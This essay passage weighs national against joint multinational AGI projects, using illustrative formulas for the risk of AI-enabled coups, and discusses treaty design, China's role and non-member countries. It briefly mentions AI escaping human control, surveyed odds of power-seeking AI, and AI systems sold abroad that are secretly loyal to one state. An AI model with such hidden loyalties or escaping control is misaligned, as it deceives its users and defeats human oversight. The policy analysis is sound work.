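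Very few people have published an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup in any state. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, put it at 10 per cent for the United States in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, and called the number "very made up". He justified it with two uncertain steps of about 40 per cent each, which multiply to 16 per cent, not 10. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a president and a company boss have separate routes to power. In Future of Life Institute's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he again guessed about 10 per cent, this time over the next 30 years, compared with about 2 per cent if AI made no difference.

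Neither guess is quite the American r, because both include coups by companies and neither assumes that the government runs a national project or wins a race. The other available figure comes from MacAskill and Hadshar, who give the leader of a democracy a 20 per cent chance of authoritarian impulses, but they chose it to illustrate an argument. If the true American risk were 10 per cent, a joint project with the same risk would gain nothing. Davidson gives no number for China but describes a "very large risk", because its leader has already completed at least half the steps a coup would need.

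A state's r also depends on how it designs the project. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could make a coup less likely than it is now, because so little currently restrains either the companies or the president. So a national project with good inspectors and a law-following AI could be safer than a hastily written treaty.

### When nobody knows who will win

In reality, governments have to choose while several states could still win. Let p be a state's chance of winning. If every state runs its own project, the overall risk is the sum, over all the states, of each one's chance of winning multiplied by its risk of unchecked rule:

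National risk = Σ (p_i × r_i)

A joint project of democracies might beat China or lose to it. If q is the chance that it beats China, then:

Joint risk = q × r_J + (1 − q) × r_China

All the inputs that follow are illustrative. Suppose the United States has an 85 per cent chance of winning, China 12 per cent and all other states together 3 per cent. Suppose also that their risks of unchecked rule are 0.20, 0.80 and 0.15. Then:

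National risk = (0.85 × 0.20) + (0.12 × 0.80) + (0.03 × 0.15) = 0.2705

China contributes more than a third of this total, although it has only about one chance in eight of winning.

Now give the joint project a risk of 0.10. Its overall risk is 0.10q + 0.80(1 − q), or 0.80 − 0.70q. This is below 0.2705 if q is greater than about 0.76. The same calculation with other inputs gives very different answers:

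| Illustrative case | National risk | r_J | Joint project is safer if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| The United States dominates the joint project | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| American checks are weaker (r = 0.50) | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| American checks are weaker and the joint project shares the weakness | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

With the starting numbers, China has a 12 per cent chance of winning if the democracies run separate national projects. A joint project would be slightly safer even if it doubled that chance to 24 per cent, because it halves the danger when the democracies win. If the joint project were slower still, it would do more harm than good, because it would further raise the chance of a win by China, the state with the fewest checks.

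In the second case the allies have seats on the board but no real power, so the joint project is as dangerous as an American one. It then has to beat China about as often as the separate projects would, 88 per cent of the time. Any delay from negotiating with allies would make the world less safe.

In the third case, the bleakest, an American victory is as likely as not to end in unchecked rule. A joint project would then be worth having even if it lost to China more often than it won. But it is hard to believe that American checks could become so weak while a project with half its computers in the United States kept its own risk at 0.10. In the fourth case, at the opposite extreme, the joint project is exactly as dangerous as its largest member, so there is almost no reason to join it.

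The truth probably lies between these two cases. Suppose the kill switches and split keys had an even chance of stopping an American leader who tried to seize the project, and nothing else could go wrong. Then r_J would be 0.25, and the joint project would be safer if q exceeded about 0.50. Even safeguards that worked half the time would help a great deal if American checks were failing.

How bad a Chinese victory would be, a frequent subject of debate about AGI, matters much less here than the strength of American checks and how far the joint project depends on them. Raising China's risk from 0.80 to 0.95 makes both options worse, so the first threshold moves only from 0.76 to 0.78. Lowering the risk to 0.50 moves the threshold to about 0.66.

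A state's risk of a coup may also rise as its lead in AI grows. Forethought suggests that somebody who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup first in whichever country leads on AI. If so, the dominant member of a joint project would be the obvious target.

### What is known about the odds

There is little to check the 85 per cent against. *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 70 per cent, which appears to be the author's confidence that the United States was much more likely than China to build transformative AI first. The author accepted a commenter's complaint that the wording was unclear. Computing power offers another rough check. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) says the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity,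 China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. These shares suggest the illustrative odds are not absurd, although a country's share of computing capacity is not its probability of winning.

Model performance points to a closer race. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, China has nearly closed the gap with the best American models (Fortune, 2026). In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points on Arena, a ranking of chatbots' relative performance. If China's chance of winning were 25 per cent and America's were 72 per cent, the national risk would rise to about 0.35, and the joint project would only need q to be above about 0.65. But whatever strengthened China against the United States would also strengthen it against a coalition.

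There seems to be no published estimate of q. Forethought lists reasons why it might be high or low without giving odds. If members pooled their money and chips, the project might fund training runs three or ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. The main reasons for doubt are bureaucracy and leaks, which also worry Bostrom. A coalition can move more slowly than the United States could alone, as long as it stays ahead of China. It would have time for a good deal of committee work if its lead were two years, but almost none if it were two months.

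There may be no state-run project. An August 2025 copy of *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a 12 per cent chance that the group that builds the first AGI would be part of a government project. Only seven people had made a forecast, and governments have become more involved since. If companies build AGI first, a joint project should be compared with regulated private development. Forethought is less sure that a joint project would be better than that, partly because it would concentrate power more.

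### Risks outside the formula

The formula assumes that the winner takes everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question this in *Against racing to AGI*. If they are right, rulers in several countries could each use AGI against their own people, as Amodei fears. Davidson describes a version in which the United States gets through safely, but Xi uses Chinese AI to make his control permanent a few years later. A joint project of democracies would then protect its members but do little for people in China.

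The formula also leaves out war and the danger that AI escapes human control. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would make both more likely. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They doubt that a nuclear-armed state would normally start a war over a rival's research, since politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But a government might risk war if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

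If separate national projects carried an extra 5 per cent chance of catastrophe that a joint project avoided, and catastrophe was about as bad as unchecked rule, the first threshold would fall from 0.76 to about 0.69. It is hard to know, though, which option carries the extra risk. A joint project would stop its members racing one another but might speed up the race with China. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. An alliance of nine rich democracies, openly building a monopoly on AGI and controlling the chip supply, might well prompt China to try.

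### Bringing China in

Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join as a non-founding member. China could buy voting shares, but it would have to stop training frontier models outside the project and would hold neither a kill switch nor part of the key. Xi seems unlikely to accept these terms unless he expects to lose the race.

China's votes could still matter. If China bought all the shares on general sale, 23 per cent of the total, it and the United States would together have 75 per cent of the votes, enough under the draft treaty to overrule all eight of America's founding allies. China and the eight allies, with 38 per cent, could also block the United States. The main proposal prevents the United States and China from overruling the allies, because it also requires the consent of six founders. If China might join, the allies have a strong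 reason to insist on that rule.

A more equal partnership would give both governments a veto. If neither leader could turn the project into a dictatorship without the other's help, and the two risks of 0.20 and 0.80 were independent, the chance of a dictatorship would be 0.20 × 0.80, or 16 per cent. If either leader could seize the project alone, the chance that at least one would do so would be 84 per cent. These figures are as illustrative as the others, but the risk depends heavily on whether each government can block the other. At 16 per cent, a project with China would be about as safe as a coalition of democracies with a 91 per cent chance of beating China, and would remove the main reason to race.

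Even the 16 per cent figure depends on the two leaders distrusting each other. They might instead agree to divide the world and help each other stay in power. Davidson thinks rule by ten people would be less bad than rule by one, but rule by two would be only very slightly better. Forethought still favours a coalition of democracies, although it accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

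The United States and China could also agree not to build superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the two governments. They would be the first members of its executive council and would check each other's compliance. Nobody would win the race while the agreement held, so the choice between a national and a joint project could wait. The two governments might find it easier to agree to stop than to share such a powerful technology. On Metaculus, the forecast probability of a US-China treaty that controls or monitors AI development was 26 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040, but only two people had made forecasts.

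### The same sum in Brazil and the Netherlands

People outside the leading countries should put different numbers into the formula, because a victory can leave the winner's democracy intact and still go badly for foreigners. Davidson thinks the United States probably wouldn't try to dominate other countries if it avoided a coup. Many powerful Americans believe in trade and democracy, and American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. A dictator could force all of those companies to charge extortionate prices. But Davidson also describes a worse possibility, in which the United States sells India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests.

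Suppose a Dutch woman and a Brazilian woman both think an American victory has a 40 per cent chance of leaving them under a power they cannot block. The Dutch woman puts that risk at 10 per cent under a joint project, because her government would be one of the founders. The Brazilian woman, whose government would not be a founder, puts it at 30 per cent. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the Dutch woman should prefer a joint project if q is above about 0.51, and the Brazilian woman should prefer one if q is above about 0.72.

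To narrow this gap, Forethought proposes giving countries that don't train frontier models cheap access to some of the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. But the members would vote on whether a country still qualified, so Brazil could lose all of this through a decision in which it had almost no say.

Another option is for mid-sized countries to build their own frontier AI. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that, between them, nations outside the United States and China have substantial computing infrastructure and most of the world's top researchers. On the illustrative numbers, their project would hardly change the overall danger. If it raised the chance of a win by another state from 3 to 10 per cent and lowered America's chance by the same amount, the national risk would fall only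 from 0.2705 to 0.267. The project's value would be mainly in bargaining, because a country with a working alternative can refuse a bad contract and ask for more votes in a joint project.

### Choosing before the result

A government has to decide before it knows p, q or r, and the American r may change with each election. Suppose r had an even chance of being 0.10 or 0.50, depending on the next president. If the government averaged over both possibilities, a joint project with a risk of 0.10 would need q above about 0.64. The threshold would be about 0.88 under the safer president and about 0.39 under the more dangerous one.

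Waiting to find out is risky, because the president who makes a joint project most valuable is also the one least likely to sign the treaty. He wouldn't count his own unchecked rule as a risk. A president who respected limits could sign first and try to bind his successor, but he might see little need to. The successor might also be able to withdraw from the treaty. In December 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent. Withdrawing would be harder if keys and data centres were in other countries.

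America's allies have a better reason to start early, because a coalition would be useful to them whoever wins. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies should agree on terms before approaching Washington. It expects American leaders to be more willing to join once they believe AI could soon improve itself very quickly, but thinks they probably will not come to believe this. The allies would then have to make their case mainly on sharing costs. If American leaders did change their minds, it might be only months before AGI, leaving little time to negotiate.
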